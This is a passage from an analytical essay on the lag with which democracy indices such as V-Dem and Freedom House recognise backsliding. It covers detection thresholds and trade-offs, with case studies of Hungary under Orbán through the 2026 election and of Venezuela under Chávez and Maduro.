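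The formulas apply only if an episode opens. If Arden's EDI falls by exactly 0.009 a year, no single year's drop reaches 0.01, so ERT never records the start of an episode. After 30 years the EDI would have fallen by 0.27, to 0.56. After another seven years, Regimes of the World would reclassify Arden as an autocracy, and ERT would still show no episode of autocratization.

Real scores are too uneven for such a steady decline, but the example shows how much can depend on tiny differences. Suppose the loss is 0.011 instead of 0.009 in every fifth year, starting with the first. The first 0.011 loss opens a possible episode, and the later ones come often enough to keep it open. In the eleventh year the total reaches 0.105, and V-Dem confirms an episode that began ten years earlier. A steady loss of 0.009 a year would add up to almost as much over the same eleven years, 0.099.

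### The ten countries that V-Dem first listed in 2026

For each of the ten newly listed countries, the year that Nord and colleagues give under "episode start" is the year before the first decline, so the decline itself begins one year later. The listed years all match those in the report's chart of the 44 ongoing episodes, which are the years before the first decline, according to the chart's note. For the United States, the list gives 2023, but the decline starts in 2024, according to a footnote in the chapter on that country.

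| Country | Year in V-Dem's list | First year of decline | Years from then to 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Croatia | 2012 | 2013 | 12 |
| Cambodia | 2015 | 2016 | 9 |
| Togo | 2016 | 2017 | 8 |
| United Kingdom | 2020 | 2021 | 4 |
| Italy | 2021 | 2022 | 3 |
| Madagascar | 2022 | 2023 | 2 |
| Slovakia | 2022 | 2023 | 2 |
| Slovenia | 2022 | 2023 | 2 |
| Kuwait | 2023 | 2024 | 1 |
| United States | 2023 | 2024 | 1 |

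The median gap is 2.5 years and the mean is 4.4. Croatia, Cambodia and Togo account for 29 of the 44 years, and half of the countries have a gap of two years or less. The report came out in March 2026, so the lag to publication is one calendar year longer for each country.

If Croatia has lost only slightly more than 0.1 in thirteen years of scores, its average loss is about 0.008 a year, less than the one-year drop needed to open an episode. Some years must have been worse than that, or V-Dem would not have listed it. V-Dem could have missed a somewhat smoother decline of the same size.

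These gaps are not quite the recognition lags defined at the beginning, because V-Dem may not have been the first to name each decline. V-Dem had also given some warning in 2025, when it put four of the ten on its Watchlist and described two more as near misses. Some may also have appeared in its reports before 2024, which used the older rule. Part of a long gap may come from revised scores for earlier years rather than new losses in 2025, and Nord and colleagues do not separate the two causes. Croatia, for example, could have looked almost stable in older editions.

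The sample also leaves out every decline that ERT has not detected yet. A country that began losing 0.01 a year in 2018 would have lost only 0.08 by 2025. Its gap would already be longer than the United Kingdom's, but it would appear only in a later year's table, or never if the decline stopped just short of 0.1. In 2025, at least 24 countries had lost half the required amount or more without being in an episode. Many of them may recover, and some of the losses are probably noise.

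The median of 2.5 years is likely too low for backsliding in general, partly because declines have become more common. According to Nord and colleagues, the number of countries in decline rose from 12 in 2005 to 44 in 2025. When more declines start each year than before, the newly detected cases overrepresent fast declines, which started recently, relative to slow ones, which started when declines were rarer. Ten countries are too few to estimate the size of the error.

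### Fewer false alarms, longer delays

V-Dem could detect slow declines earlier with a lower threshold, but it would also report more declines that never happened. New data can reverse a verdict near the cut-off. Sierra Leone and Sudan were on V-Dem's list in 2025 but dropped off in 2026, when the new data put them just below the 0.1 threshold. Yearly changes are usually too small to be informative alone. The four principal investigators note in their commentary that the LDI changed by a statistically significant amount between 2024 and 2025 in only 4 of 179 countries, although 44 were in an episode.

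Statisticians have studied this trade-off in general, for example to decide when a factory should stop a machine that may have gone out of adjustment. Suppose a country's true level suddenly drops and stays down, and an observer sees one score a year. For a good detection rule, the average delay in years is roughly

delay ≈ ln(A) / (δ²/2σ²)

- A is the average number of years between false alarms when nothing has changed.
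- δ is the size of the drop.
- σ is the noise, the typical error in one year's score.

The denominator is the average evidence for a change that each new score adds. It is larger when the score drops further relative to the noise. The numerator is the evidence the observer needs before raising the alarm. It grows with A because an observer who wants fewer false alarms has to wait for stronger evidence.

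If the observer accepts one false alarm per country every 100 years, ln(A) is 4.6. A drop as large as the noise then takes about 9 years to detect, and a drop twice as large takes about 2.3 years. These figures are only an illustration, since V-Dem doesn't use such a rule. Backsliding is also usually gradual, so the change is very small at first and harder to detect than the formula suggests.

With 179 countries, one false alarm per country every 100 years would mean almost two a year worldwide, which is a lot compared with the ten new countries in the 2026 report. To have only one false alarm per decade worldwide, the observer would need an A of about 1,800 years. That would make false alarms 18 times rarer but lengthen the delays by about 60 percent, to 15 years for the smaller drop and 3.7 years for the larger one.

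Accepting more false alarms in exchange for faster detection looks like a much worse trade. To detect the smaller drop in 4.6 years rather than 9, the observer would have to tolerate one false alarm per country every ten years, or about 18 a year worldwide. An organization that announced the decline of 18 healthy countries every year would soon lose credibility, and governments that really were dismantling democracy could point to its mistakes.

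Better measurement would shorten the delay without more false alarms. Halving the noise would cut the delay from 9 years to 2.3, because the delay is proportional to the square of the noise. If the errors of V-Dem's experts were independent, this would take four times as many experts per country, or about twenty for each questionnaire instead of five. But experts on the same country often rely on the same news reports, and an expert who underestimates a problem one year will probably do so again the next. Quadrupling the number of experts would therefore reduce the noise by less than half, and would not remove the errors they share.

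## Hungary: who said what, and when

In April 2010, an alliance led by Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament, enough to replace the constitution without opposition votes. Nord and colleagues now use 2009 as the last year before Hungary's decline and classify the country as an electoral autocracy from 2018 onward. Each observer therefore has two lags, one from 2010 to its first publication that named a decline and one from 2018 to its first publication that no longer called Hungary a democracy.

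### The constitution and the first warnings

Fidesz had not mentioned a new constitution or electoral system in its campaign. But in 2009 Orbán's biographer, József Debreczeni, had predicted that Orbán would win, and that if he got enough seats to rewrite the constitution, he would turn his majority into an "impregnable fortress."

Parliament passed 365 laws in the government's first twenty months, including 49 cardinal laws, which only a two-thirds majority can change. *Hungary* (Gabriel 2016) describes a 2010 media law that compelled journalists to reveal their sources to the authorities on request and set up a Media Council whose members all belonged to the ruling party. In 2011 the governing parties introduced a new constitution as a private member's bill, which kept debate short, and nobody else voted for it. It ended the right of any citizen to challenge a law before the Constitutional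 Court. The government also filled the court with its own people and took away many of its powers. A new electoral law followed the same year, again without meaningful debate or opposition support.

The first verdict came in January 2011, before the new constitution and less than a year into Orbán's term. In an essay in the newspaper *Népszabadság*, János Kornai, an economist known for his work on socialist planned economies, wrote that Hungary had been a democracy for two decades and was now an autocracy.

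Others warned about what would happen after the next election. In a 2011 resolution, the European Parliament argued that future elections would matter less, because the government was writing its policies into laws that an ordinary majority could not repeal. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, called the wide use of these "cardinal laws" a serious threat to democracy. In 2012 the Princeton scholar Kim Lane Scheppele and two Hungarian colleagues, Miklós Bánkuti and Gábor Halmai, pointed out that Fidesz had appointed officials for unusually long terms. The new public prosecutor and the head of the state audit office would stay in office through several elections and could obstruct any other party that won one.

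Scheppele also offered a reason ratings might miss all this. In 2013 she called Hungary a "Frankenstate," a state made of parts that look reasonable on their own and do harm only in combination. A long term for a prosecutor is a normal way to protect the office from politicians, and many democracies require more than a simple majority for some laws. The harm comes when one party fills all the long-term posts and writes all the protected laws. A questionnaire that covers one institution at a time can easily miss that combination.

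The Bertelsmann Transformation Index (BTI), a German rating published every two years since 2006, includes an indicator of whether elected leaders have the effective power to govern. Hungary received a perfect score on it in every edition up to 2016 because its government did have that power. But the government was using its power to restrict later governments. A new Budget Council can veto any budget that adds to the national debt, and the president can dissolve parliament if it has not passed a budget by the end of March. The indicator did not capture these restrictions because it was designed to detect armies and former dictators who keep some power after a transition to democracy.

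### The record from 2010 to 2026

Freedom House rates Hungary in *Nations in Transit* as well as in *Freedom in the World*. *Nations in Transit* covers only formerly communist countries. It averages scores for seven areas, such as elections, media and corruption, and places each country in one of five categories, from consolidated democracy to consolidated authoritarian regime.

| Year | What happened in Hungary | What observers published |
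| --- | --- | --- |
| 2010 | Fidesz wins two thirds of the seats and passes the media law | *Freedom in the World*: Free, with the best possible ratings |
| 2011 | Parliament adopts the constitution and the electoral law | Kornai: an autocracy. European Parliament: future elections will matter less |
| 2012 | The constitution takes effect | Bánkuti, Halmai and Scheppele: appointees will outlast elections |
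| 2013 | The government campaigns against human rights groups | Scheppele: a "Frankenstate" |
| 2014 | Fidesz wins 67 percent of seats with 45 percent of votes. Orbán announces an "illiberal state" | BTI: a defective democracy |
| 2015 | | *Nations in Transit*: no longer a consolidated democracy |
| 2016 | *Népszabadság*, the country's most influential newspaper, closes | V-Dem country report: a credible democracy in marginal decline |
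| 2017 | New laws target foreign-funded groups and the Central European University | The political scientist Daniel Kelemen: an electoral authoritarian regime |
| 2018 | Fidesz wins its third two-thirds majority. Friendly businessmen give 476 media titles to a pro-government foundation | *Nations in Transit*: closer to hybrid regimes. European Parliament: asks member states to examine a breach of EU values |
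| 2019 | The government takes the research institutes away from the Academy of Sciences. The opposition wins Budapest | *Freedom in the World*: Partly Free |
| 2020 | The government increases pressure on the courts | V-Dem: an electoral autocracy. *Nations in Transit*: a hybrid regime, not a democracy |
| 2022 | Fidesz wins again | European Parliament: an electoral autocracy |
| 2026 | Orbán loses to Péter Magyar's Tisza party | V-Dem, a month before the vote: an electoral autocracy since 2018 |

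*Népszabadság*, which closed in 2016, was the newspaper that had published Kornai's essay. Reporters Without Borders called the closure politically motivated.

### Freedom House: early scores and late categories

Freedom House lowered Hungary's score in every edition of *Nations in Transit* from 2011 to 2018. But in *Freedom in the World*, which it also publishes, Hungary's scores for most areas stayed fairly stable until after the 2014 election. Freedom House rated Hungary Free until 2019, although by 2018 Hungary had the lowest score of any EU member.

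The categories in *Nations in Transit* also changed slowly. Hungary was still a "semi-consolidated democracy" in the 2017 edition, according to Budapest Business Journal's *Freedom House sees Hungarian democracy crumbling*. Hegedüs (2017) reported that Hungary's score worsened again in the next edition, from 3.54 to 3.71 on a scale where 7 was the worst. Freedom House wrote that Hungary was moving away from constitutional and liberal democracies and toward the region's hybrid regimes.

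By 2020 Freedom House had reversed the scale, so that 7 is now the best score, which can mislead anyone who compares editions. Végh, who wrote the 2021 chapter on Hungary, gave the country 3.71, the same number as in the 2018 edition, but the 2018 score would be 4.29 on the new scale. As a percentage of the way from the worst possible score to the best, Hungary fell from about 55% in the 2018 edition to 51% in 2019, 49% in 2020 and 45% in 2021.

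One of the smaller drops in score ended Hungary's classification as a democracy. A semi-consolidated democracy needs at least 51 percent, according to Daily News Hungary's *Freedom House*, so Hungary was already at the very bottom of its category. *Nations in Transit 2020* (Filippov 2020) lists three quarter-point reductions, for elections, local government and corruption. Averaged over seven areas, they lowered the total by only 0.11 points, and two of the three would have been enough to reclassify Hungary as a hybrid regime.

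The opposition did fairly well in 2019. Its parties had agreed on joint candidates for the October local elections, and they took Budapest and won the mayor's office in 10 of the 23 cities with county-level rights. Filippov bases the verdict on the whole decade, including the capture of public media, the changes to electoral and campaign finance law, and the loyalists in charge of supposedly independent institutions. He doesn't present 2019 as the year in which democracy ended. Fidesz had largely built the system by 2014, but a reader who followed only the categories would have learned about it in 2020.

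Zoltán Kovács, the Hungarian government's spokesman for international communication, replied that Freedom House had become "the fist of the party that is the Soros network" and downgraded anyone who did not share its liberal views. The Helsinki Committee for Human Rights in Serbia's *Hungary is no longer a democracy, Poland is about* reprints his response. His response accuses Freedom House of bias but does not challenge any of the events Filippov relied on. If the bias had been strong, Freedom House would probably also have taken Hungary out of the Free group much earlier than 2019.

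### V-Dem: from marginal decline to the worst case

V-Dem's first detailed report on Hungary, by Gabriel, came out in September 2016 but used data that ended in 2012. She described the media law and the constitution accurately and called them a move away from democracy, but she found Hungary "credibly democratic now" and its decline slow and marginal. By the time the report was published, Fidesz had won another election under its own electoral law and Orbán had given his speech about the illiberal state.

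Hungary then lost its status as a liberal democracy. ifa's *From Poland to Fiji*, which covers changes up to 2017, lists Hungary with Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia among the EU countries that had dropped to electoral democracy. In June 2019, V-Dem's *Democratic Declines in Hungary* traced the decline to Orbán's return to office in 2010.

In March 2020, Lührmann, Maerz and colleagues reported in *Autocratization Surges* (2020) that Hungary had become the first EU member that was not a democracy, and placed the change between 2018 and 2019. Hungary's LDI had dropped from 0.76 in 2009 to 0.40 in 2019, and they called it the most extreme case of democratic regression in recent times. In three and a half years, V-Dem's assessment of Hungary had gone from marginal decline to the worst recent case.

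Gabriel may still have read her data correctly, since her figures stopped in 2012 and much of the damage came later. V-Dem's experts may also have judged 2010 to 2012 more harshly in hindsight.

V-Dem's 2020 edition classified Hungary as a democracy in 2018 and an electoral autocracy in 2019. The current edition dates the change only one year earlier. Nord and colleagues report that Hungary's LDI score fell by 0.451 from 2009 to 2025. Scores from different editions are not strictly comparable, but comparing this figure with the earlier edition's suggests that about four fifths of the fall had happened by 2019, the last year V-Dem covered when it first called Hungary an electoral autocracy.

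Part of the delay comes from the order in which the scores fell. Lührmann and colleagues show that Hungary's scores for media and civil society declined well before its score for free and fair elections, which dropped in 2014. They argue that this order makes strategic sense because a government that controls the press and has weakened civil society has less to fear if it manipulates an election.

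The method probably exaggerates the pattern, because V-Dem reassesses its election questions only when a country votes. Parliament passed the new electoral law in 2011, but it could not affect the scores on those questions until the 2014 election. The law as written in 2011 already favored Fidesz. In a simulation by the political scientist Gábor Tóka, the new rules would have given the party 8 percent more seats in 2010 than it won.

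### The milder ratings

The BTI reported Hungary's backsliding earlier than *Freedom in the World* but did not classify the country as an autocracy. In its 2016 edition, Hungary missed the standard for a democracy in consolidation on seven of eight indicators. The BTI classifies a country as an autocracy if it scores below a minimum on at least one of seven indicators. The minimum is 6 out of 10 for free elections and 4 for the others. Hungary was close to the minimum on free elections and on the separation of powers.

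The Economist Intelligence Unit has kept Hungary among its flawed democracies. The tenth edition of its index ranked the country 56th, level with Lesotho, according to Budapest Business Journal's *EIU democracy further weakening in Hungary*. The index averages five categories, and two of them, political participation and political culture, mostly concern citizens. Hungarians kept voting and supporting democracy when their government captured the courts, so these categories can keep the average up. A flawed democracy can also score anywhere from just above 6 to 8, so a country can decline for a long time without being reclassified.

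Polity gave Hungary its maximum score of 10 for every year up to 2018, so it showed no decline during Orbán's first eight years back in office. The index barely covers the press, and Hungary continued to hold multiparty elections on schedule.

### The European Parliament

In a non-binding declaration in September 2022, the European Parliament said that Hungary was no longer a full democracy and had become an electoral autocracy. Four years earlier, according to CounterVortex, it had asked member states to determine whether Hungary was at risk of breaching the EU's founding values. The Week's *Hungary cannot be called a fully functional democracy* (2022) quotes the lawmakers as citing an "increasing consensus among experts." The vote adds little independent evidence about Hungary because the Parliament was partly repeating what others had already concluded. The 2020 ratings took more than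 two years to become the official position of an EU institution.

### The lag for each observer

The table shows how many calendar years each observer lagged behind V-Dem's current dates. A January 2011 publication about a change in 2010 therefore has a lag of one year, even if it appeared only months after the change.

| Observer | First finding of a decline | Lag from 2010 | First finding that Hungary was not a democracy | Compared with 2018 |
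| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kornai | 2011 | 1 year | 2011 | 7 years early |
| Bánkuti, Halmai and Scheppele | 2012 | 2 years | | |
| Kelemen | | | 2017 | 1 year early |
| European Parliament | 2011 | 1 year | 2022 | 4 years late |
| *Nations in Transit* | 2011 | 1 year | 2020 | 2 years late |
| BTI, change of category | 2014 | 4 years | | |
| V-Dem | 2016 | 6 years | 2020 | 2 years late |
| *Freedom in the World*, change of status | 2019 | 9 years | | |

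By 2012, a famous economist, a group of constitutional lawyers, the European Parliament and one of Freedom House's own publications had all publicly described the decline of Hungarian democracy. *Freedom in the World* still labeled the country Free. The long lags were mainly in category labels like this one and in V-Dem, which released its first full dataset only in 2016.

Kornai's early verdict is harder to judge. If Hungary became an autocracy in 2018, he was wrong when he wrote in 2011, though right about the direction. If he was right at the time, V-Dem's date is seven years too late, and its lag in applying the label is nine years instead of two. The table also favors V-Dem because its lag is counted from a date its own experts supplied. Kornai was mostly concerned with checks on the government, many of which had gone by early 2011, while V-Dem's line between democracy and autocracy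 depends on elections and the freedoms around them, which deteriorated later. They could therefore agree on all the facts about 2011 and still disagree about whether to call Hungary an autocracy.

### What scholars called it in 2018

The political scientist Matthijs Bogaards surveyed the terms scholars had used for Hungary's political system by 2018 and found no consensus. The most pessimistic scholars wrote of an "elected autocracy" or a slide toward "semi-dictatorship." Others called it a hybrid regime, between democracy and autocracy. Still others kept the word democracy but qualified it, as in "populist democracy," "selective democracy" or "simulated democracy." The most common adjective was "illiberal," which Orbán had used himself.

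Bogaards proposed "diffusely defective democracy." He started from an older theory that treats a democracy as five connected parts: elections, rights of political participation, civil rights, checks on the executive, and the power of elected leaders to govern. Each type of defective democracy has its main weakness in some of these parts. Earlier studies had found countries with one or two such types of defect. Hungary had all four:

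- Elections and participation: the electoral system favored Fidesz, and the party had packed the electoral commission and much of the media.
- Civil rights: corruption had become more centralized, and the government was putting pressure on universities and refugees.
- Checks on the executive: the Constitutional Court was no longer an effective limit on the government.
- The power to govern: cardinal laws and long-term appointees would restrict any future government.

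He argued that no single defect was severe enough to make Hungary an autocracy. Orbán had been careful not to cross that line in any one area. But together the defects weakened the whole system. This also helps explain the confusion over what to call the regime, since scholars of courts, media and elections each saw a different part of the damage.

Bogaards wrote this in the same year that V-Dem now gives for the end of Hungarian democracy. They disagree less than their labels suggest, since he put Hungary just above the line, with its defects growing worse, and V-Dem puts it just below. They also combine weaknesses differently. In the theory Bogaards used, a country becomes an autocracy only if one part fails badly enough. V-Dem's EDI multiplies its components, so several moderate weaknesses can together produce a low score. For example, diffuse defects could reasonably be represented by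 a score of 0.75 on each of the five components. The formula from the earlier section would then give an EDI of 0.49, just below the cut-off for a democracy, while Bogaards's theory would still classify the country as one.

### The election of April 2026

Orbán lost the April 2026 election. Magyar, whom few Hungarians had heard of three years earlier, led Tisza to 71 percent of the seats and became prime minister. If Hungary was an autocracy, it seems odd that its ruler could lose this badly and then hand over power.

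The objection draws on the political scientist Adam Przeworski's definition of democracy as "a system in which parties lose elections." A government that can lose has to worry about what voters want, which is much of what people value in democracy. Hungarian voters removed Orbán by ordinary means, which people who called Hungary an autocracy had for years implied was no longer possible. On this view, V-Dem and the European Parliament had mistaken a dominant and rather unscrupulous party for a dictatorship, and Bogaards's more cautious label was closer to the truth.

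An electoral autocracy is defined by the terms of its elections, not by who wins them. Unfair terms make it harder for the opposition to win, but a government will still lose if it becomes unpopular enough. Scheppele (2026), in *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?*, accordingly treats the result as a victory for an aspiring democrat within an autocratic system.

Hungary had already seen a small version of this in 2019. Filippov describes that year's local elections as heavily tilted by state money, state institutions and biased media, but the opposition still won Budapest. Fidesz accepted the defeat. Two months later, it used its majority to change parliament's rules so that only members elected by the same party could form a parliamentary group. This made it harder for the opposition parties to repeat their cooperation at the national level.

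The scale of Tisza's victory is weaker evidence for a fair contest than it looks, because the 2011 electoral law gives the largest party a far larger share of seats than of votes. In 2014, Fidesz won 67 percent of seats with 45 percent of the vote. The law was written for elections in which Fidesz came first, but when Tisza came first instead, it probably received much of the bonus. Scheppele writes that Magyar won by reverse-engineering Orbán's electoral playbook.

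Fidesz's defeat is evidence against calling Hungary an electoral autocracy, but its victories in 2018 and 2022 are evidence for the label and should also be counted. If, to use invented numbers, governments lose half of all national elections in democracies but only one in six in electoral autocracies, a defeat is three times as likely in a democracy, and each victory is 1.67 times as likely in an electoral autocracy. The two victories together then favor the label by 2.8 to 1, which nearly cancels the defeat's 3 to 1 against it. Other numbers would change the balance. Election results alone can't settle whether the label fits, and it is more informative to ask how much the government controlled the media, the state's money and the electoral rules before each vote.

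The defeat does rule out the stronger claim that elections in Orbán's Hungary were only for show. It also proves wrong anyone who expected him to stay in power regardless of how people voted.

Magyar's government will now test the early warnings about appointees and protected laws. Bogaards thought that a new government could regain full control only if it had a two-thirds majority and the Budget Council did not abuse its powers. Magyar has that majority, but most governments that could have replaced Orbán would have lacked it and governed under laws they could not change. Scheppele warns that many of Orbán's appointees can still block decisions, and that the new government has inherited an empty treasury and a hollowed-out state.

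The precedents she cites are mixed. In a study of 102 attempts to reverse autocratization between 1900 and 2023, nearly 70 percent ended in democracy. Of the 39 countries whose democracies had broken down completely, 33 became democracies again. But over the last thirty years, 90 percent of the democracies that recovered from autocratic capture had another episode of autocratization within five years. Many observers were slow to recognize Hungary's backsliding after 2010, and an observer who declares it a restored democracy soon after the election could therefore make the opposite mistake.

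V-Dem's experts will rate 2026 knowing that Orbán lost. If some of them conclude that the 2018 and 2022 elections must have been fairer than they thought and revise their old answers, a later edition could move the start of electoral autocracy to a later year or remove the label from some years. Hungary was close enough to the cut-off in 2018 that small revisions could change its classification, and the start date has already moved once.

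## Venezuela: two decades of disagreement

Hugo Chávez took office in February 1999, and Freedom House moved Venezuela from Free to Partly Free in its edition covering that year. It did not rate the country Not Free until early 2017. In the years between, observers mostly knew the same facts but disagreed about whether Venezuela was still a democracy.

### From the constituent assembly to the boycott

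Chávez, an army officer who had tried to seize power in a 1992 coup, won the presidency in December 1998 with 56 percent of the vote. He had promised to replace a political system that two parties had dominated for decades. In April 1999 voters approved convening a constituent assembly, in July they elected its members, and in December they ratified the constitution it had written. Chávez's supporters dominated the assembly, which claimed power over all existing institutions, and the old Congress and Supreme Court were abolished.

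Freedom House said it downgraded Venezuela mainly because of the abolition of Congress and the judiciary, along with Chávez's "parallel government of military cronies." It changed the country's rating for political rights from 2 to 4 and for civil liberties from 3 to 4, on scales where 1 is best and 7 is worst. Its rules make a downgrade more likely after a sudden event like this one than during a gradual decline. In Hungary, where the parliament and the Constitutional Court stayed in place, the same change of status took nine years.

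The early verdict looked less certain over the next few years. Chávez won a new election in 2000, but opposition parties took most governorships and about half of the mayors' offices. In April 2002, after 19 people had died during a huge protest against the government, part of the opposition removed him by force. Dissident officers carried out the coup with the support of leading business groups, and their provisional government tried to dismiss the elected National Assembly. Loyal troops and protesters brought Chávez back within days. Human Rights Watch (2008) later accused Chávez of sacrificing basic guarantees to his political agenda, but its Americas director still called the coup the most dramatic blow to Venezuelan democracy in ten years.

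Chávez's opponents next collected enough signatures to force a recall vote, which he won in August 2004 with 58 percent. Independent observers found credible reports of harassment but did not think it had affected the outcome. Afterward, tens of thousands of people who had signed the petition could not get government jobs or contracts. Also in 2004, the National Assembly enlarged the Supreme Tribunal, the country's highest court, from 20 to 32 judges and let a simple majority of legislators appoint them. Human Rights Watch's *Venezuela*, a review of the events of 2009, describes this as the political takeover of the court.

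In December 2005 the opposition boycotted the legislative election because it feared that the voting machines and fingerprint scanners would together reveal how people had voted. Turnout was only 25 percent, and government supporters won all 167 seats. A legislature with no opposition members would normally be strong evidence of authoritarian rule, but the opposition's boycott had helped to produce this one.

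### Freedom House's two verdicts

In May 2007 the government took RCTV, a popular television station that opposed Chávez, off the air, citing its conduct during the 2002 coup. Other stations had been just as hostile then but escaped similar punishment after toning down their criticism. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2008* (2008) noted new restrictions on protest, the media and universities but still called Venezuela an electoral democracy. Most observers had considered the voting in the 2006 presidential election free and fair, and in December 2007 Chávez lost a referendum on changing the constitution and accepted the result.

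One year later, the press release for Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2009* (2009) announced that Venezuela no longer qualified as an electoral democracy. Freedom House based its list of electoral democracies mainly on the quality of elections and kept it separate from the three status labels. Venezuela's status remained Partly Free for another eight years. In 2010, a writer could therefore correctly cite Freedom House to say either that Venezuela was not a democracy or that it was partly free.

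| Year covered | Status | Political rights, civil liberties | What Freedom House reported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1998 | Free | 2, 3 | |
| 1999 | Partly Free | 4, 4 | Chávez abolishes Congress and the judiciary |
| 2007 | Partly Free | 4, 4 | An electoral democracy, with new restrictions |
| 2008 | Partly Free | | No longer an electoral democracy |
| 2011 | Partly Free | 5, 5 | A fair count, but almost no separation of powers |
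| 2015 | Partly Free | 5, 5 | The opposition wins the legislature |
| 2016 | Not Free | 6, 5 | The courts strip the legislature of its powers |
| 2017 | Not Free | 6, 5 | A new constituent assembly supplants the legislature |

The ratings for 2007 are the same as those for 1999, although in the meantime the government had packed the highest court, given itself control over broadcast content and closed RCTV. The downgrade for 1999 may already have allowed for a weak judiciary. A seven-point scale is also too coarse to register every loss.

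Other raters and governments disagreed just as much. In April 2011, the U.S. State Department's *2010 Country Reports on Human Rights Practices* (2011) described Venezuela as a "multiparty constitutional democracy." The United States had no ambassador in Caracas that year because relations between the two governments were so bad, so political hostility evidently doesn't always produce a harsh label. Freedom House's *Countries at the Crossroads 2011* (2011), part of a separate series of country studies, described Venezuela as electoral authoritarian since at least 2009, when an amendment allowed unlimited reelection. The Bertelsmann Stiftung's *BTI 2012* (2012) gave the country 4.40 out of 10 for its political system and ranked it 85th of 128.

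The Economist Intelligence Unit classified Venezuela as a hybrid regime and moved it to the authoritarian group only in its index for 2017. Caracas Chronicles, a Venezuelan news site, reported on that edition in *Democracy Retrenches Globally, Collapses Locally* (2018). Polity's score for Venezuela was below zero in Chávez's last years, rose above zero after his death in 2013, and fell below zero again under his successor, Nicolás Maduro. Freedom House recorded no such recovery, and its *Freedom in the World 2014* (2014) took another point off political rights for 2013.

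### An accurate count in an unfair contest

Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2012* (2012) describes Venezuela as "not an electoral democracy" and, in the next sentence, calls its vote count fair. Both can be true because counting is only one part of an election, and Venezuela's government interfered with others: who could run, what voters heard during the campaign, how opposition supporters were treated, and how votes turned into seats.

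Before the state and local elections of November 2008, the comptroller, a nominally independent official, disqualified more than 300 candidates. The National Lawyers Guild's *NLG delegation observes Venezuelan regional elections*, a report by American lawyers who observed the vote, defended the procedure. Disqualified candidates had received notice, hearings and a right of appeal, and according to the Venezuelan embassy most of them belonged to parties allied with the government. But barring one popular opponent can affect competition more than barring ten obscure allies, and those disqualified included Leopoldo López, a well-known opposition politician. In 2011, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled that Venezuela had to let him run because he faced no formal charges, but Venezuela's Supreme Tribunal refused to carry out the ruling.

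The 2010 legislative election shows how an accurate vote count can still produce an unfair result. Chávez's party won 48 percent of the vote and the main opposition alliance a little over 47 percent. Under an electoral law the government had passed the year before, the party received 98 of 165 seats, or 59 percent, and the alliance 65 seats, or 39 percent.

Jimmy Carter said in 2012 that, of the 92 elections his organization, the Carter Center, had monitored, Venezuela's process was the best in the world. Defenders of the government's democratic credentials often quoted him. He was mainly praising the voting machines, which print a paper record that auditors can compare with the electronic total. The Carter Center knew the country well, and its *Observing Political Change in Venezuela* documents its missions from the early Chávez years. But its expertise in vote counting could not establish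 whether television coverage, public money and candidate bans had made the contest unfair. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2013* (2013) lists the abuse of state resources among the reasons Chávez won the election held a few weeks after Carter's remark.

The accurate count still let voters defeat the government in the 2007 referendum and the 2015 legislative election. Someone who had called Venezuela a dictatorship in 2006 would have struggled to explain either result.

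### What the scholars disagreed about

Michael Coppedge, who later helped found V-Dem, set out the central disagreement early in Chávez's presidency in *Venezuela: Popular Sovereignty versus Liberal Democracy*. Chávez had a strong claim to be democratic if democracy means that the government does what most people want, because large majorities had voted for him, the constituent assembly and the new constitution. But if democracy also requires independent courts, a legislature that can block the president, and protection for minorities, Venezuela had lost much of it by 2000.

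Sympathetic scholars such as the historian Steve Ellner gave more weight to majority rule and to participation by people whom the old parties had neglected. They could point to the health and literacy programs Chávez started in poor neighborhoods and to high turnout in the recall vote. Much of the money for the programs came from rising oil prices, as the Congressional Research Service's *Venezuela* notes. The participation was still real, but the spending makes it harder to tell support for the political project from gratitude for the programs. The support also weakened. Corrales (2011) found that the urban poor no longer disproportionately backed the ruling party in the 2010 election.

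Others thought that the government had made competition too unequal for Venezuela to count as a democracy. In *Venezuela: Crowding Out the Opposition* (2007), Javier Corrales and Michael Penfold argued that Chávez could weaken his opponents without banning them, by handing out state benefits selectively and discriminating against people who had sided with the opposition. One example is the blacklist of people who had signed the recall petition. In 2012 Scott Mainwaring called the system "participatory competitive authoritarianism." He accepted the defenders' point about participation but not their conclusion, since a regime can involve poor citizens in politics more than its predecessor did and still use the state to keep its opponents from winning.

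In 2013, Steven Levitsky and James Loxton compared Chávez with presidents of Peru, Bolivia and Ecuador to explain why presidents like him tend to erode democracy. A populist outsider wins by promising to get rid of the political establishment, has little experience with legislatures or courts, and then finds the establishment in control of both. He can compromise with the establishment or appeal directly to voters to override it, as Chávez did in 1999. On this account, Chávez's popularity made it easier for him to attack other institutions, so his election victories are poor evidence that democracy was safe.

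A narrower defense was that the government had followed its own rules. Around 2010, a witness told Canada's parliament that power was becoming more concentrated and that opposition media in particular were under pressure, but did not think one could speak of a constitutional rupture (testimony reproduced on openparliament.ca). This was a reasonable answer to a legal question, but Chávez's allies had largely written the constitution and chosen the judges who interpreted it, so its survival was weak evidence that his power was limited.

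By the end of 2010, defenders of Chávez could no longer appeal to popular sovereignty by saying that he was overriding other institutions because most voters wanted him to. His party had won less than half of the vote in that year's legislative election. Before the new legislature met, the outgoing one, in which the party still had a supermajority largely because of the 2005 boycott, gave Chávez the power to legislate by decree for 18 months. He used it to enact 23 laws in 2011, while the National Assembly passed 19.

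Scholars have continued to revise their dates. Corrales (2015) described Chávez's Venezuela as a hybrid regime that moved rapidly toward authoritarianism. *Venezuela's Autocratization, 1999–2021* (Corrales 2024) describes semi-authoritarianism in the 2000s and full authoritarianism from 2015 onward. V-Dem's current data put the end of democracy in the early 2000s, several years before Freedom House removed the country from its list. This suggests that experts looking back tend to side with the early critics, though it doesn't show that those critics had better evidence than their opponents. Nord and colleagues now place Venezuela and Nicaragua among the countries with the world's lowest LDI scores.

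### What the government did after opposition gains

Chávez and Maduro each lost a national vote, and the opposition gained ground in others. People reasonably took these results as a sign that elections still mattered. The government's responses to these setbacks were better evidence of how much they mattered. Freedom House's reports describe each response but do not present the responses as a pattern.

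| Opposition success | What followed |
| --- | --- |
| December 2007: voters reject a package of constitutional amendments | In July 2008 Chávez decrees 26 laws that appear to include some of the rejected measures. In February 2009 a second referendum abolishes term limits |
| November 2008: opposition candidates win 5 of 22 states and the mayoralty of greater Caracas | In March and April 2009 the legislature lets the national government take over state functions and cut state budgets |
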